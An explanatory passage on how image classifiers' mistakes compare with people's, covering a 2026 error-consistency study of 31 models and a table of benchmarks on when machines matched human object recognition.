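In a March 2026 study, Xu and colleagues examined mistakes in more detail by comparing the answers of 31 models with the human answers that Geirhos and colleagues had collected for 14 of their 17 kinds of altered picture. The models were 13 convolutional networks, 9 from a group the researchers call vision transformers, and 9 vision-language models such as CLIP.

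Earlier studies had often averaged over all strengths of a distortion, from barely visible to hopeless. Xu and colleagues instead sorted the conditions by how hard they were for people:

Δ = (mean logit accuracy when altered − mean logit accuracy when unaltered) / s.

Here s is the standard deviation of people's logit accuracy on unaltered pictures, which was 0.28. Their mean logit accuracy on those pictures was 2.14, or about 89% accuracy. If a certain amount of blur lowers accuracy to 80%, a logit of 1.39, then Δ is about −2.7. Blur and noise with the same Δ are equally hard for people, even though they look different.

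Xu and colleagues used a statistical method to divide the conditions into four groups, from those with almost no effect to those in which people could only guess. They left the last group out when comparing models, because people do not agree with one another on those pictures, and used the moderately hard and very hard ones.

The researchers averaged two measures. Error consistency measures whether a person and a model fail on the same pictures, and misclassification agreement measures whether they give the same wrong answer when both fail. The researchers then divided this average by the same average for pairs of people, so a model that agreed with people as well as people agree with each other would score 1.

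Overall, no model came close to agreeing with people as much as people agreed with each other. Vision-language models were the most consistently similar to people. Convolutional networks resembled people more than vision transformers did on moderately hard pictures, but less on very hard ones. With strong blur or noise, the error consistency between people and convolutional networks was close to zero. However, on moderately hard pictures, several models gave the same wrong answers as people almost as often as other people did, even though the models tended to fail on different pictures from people.

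The vision-language models' closer match to people may come from their training images rather than from learning language, because they had trained on far larger web collections, while most of the other models had trained only on ImageNet. The comparison of designs is also slightly imprecise, because the "vision transformers" include EfficientNet, which is a convolutional network. Nearly all of the pictures were computer-made distortions, and only the sketches came from the four test sets.

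In the third experiment of *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, CoCa's answers on ObjectNet agreed with people's more than people's answers agreed with each other's. This seems to contradict the study, but it is compatible with CoCa making quite different mistakes from people. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which tends to rise with accuracy, and CoCa was more accurate than the average person.

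A classifier that makes different mistakes from people can be useful for checking their work, because it may be right where they are wrong. But its errors are harder to foresee, and Xu and colleagues argue that human-like errors would make a model more predictable and easier to trust.

### When machines matched people

There is no single date at which machines caught up with people at recognising objects. The published comparisons give different answers:

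| Test | Human baseline | Machines | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, top-5, one official label | One practised annotator | Trained only on ImageNet | Level in early 2015, ahead by the end of the year |
| ImageNet, several permitted labels | Best of five trained labellers | Any training data | Level in 2020 |
| 17 kinds of altered picture, 16 classes | People who saw each picture for 200 ms | Any training data | Level or ahead on 12 kinds by 2021, behind on sketches |
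| ObjectNet, choice of nine names | Average of 398 people after 50 ms | CoCa, a web-trained design from 2022 | Ahead, 92% to 86% |
| ObjectNet, same nine classes, any word | 25 people with no time limit | CoCa, choosing among 1,000 names | Behind, 70% to 94% |

The last two rows differ mainly in the test conditions. Models released since CoCa may well have closed the remaining gap, but nobody appears to have tested people and the strongest models of 2026 on the same ObjectNet photographs. No date can be given for closing the gap on ImageNet-R, because nobody has measured people's accuracy on its 200 classes.

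The date also depends on what the machine may learn from. None of the classifiers described here that learned only from ImageNet's photographs came near the human estimate on ObjectNet, but CLIP, which learned from images across the web, was within 23 points of it in 2021. CLIP had seen millions of drawings in training, which doesn't matter to someone who wants software to sort drawings but matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether machines learn to see as efficiently as people. A fair limit for that second purpose would be roughly what a child sees by the age of five. The most generous estimate of that is 254 million images, fewer than the 400 million on which CLIP trained.
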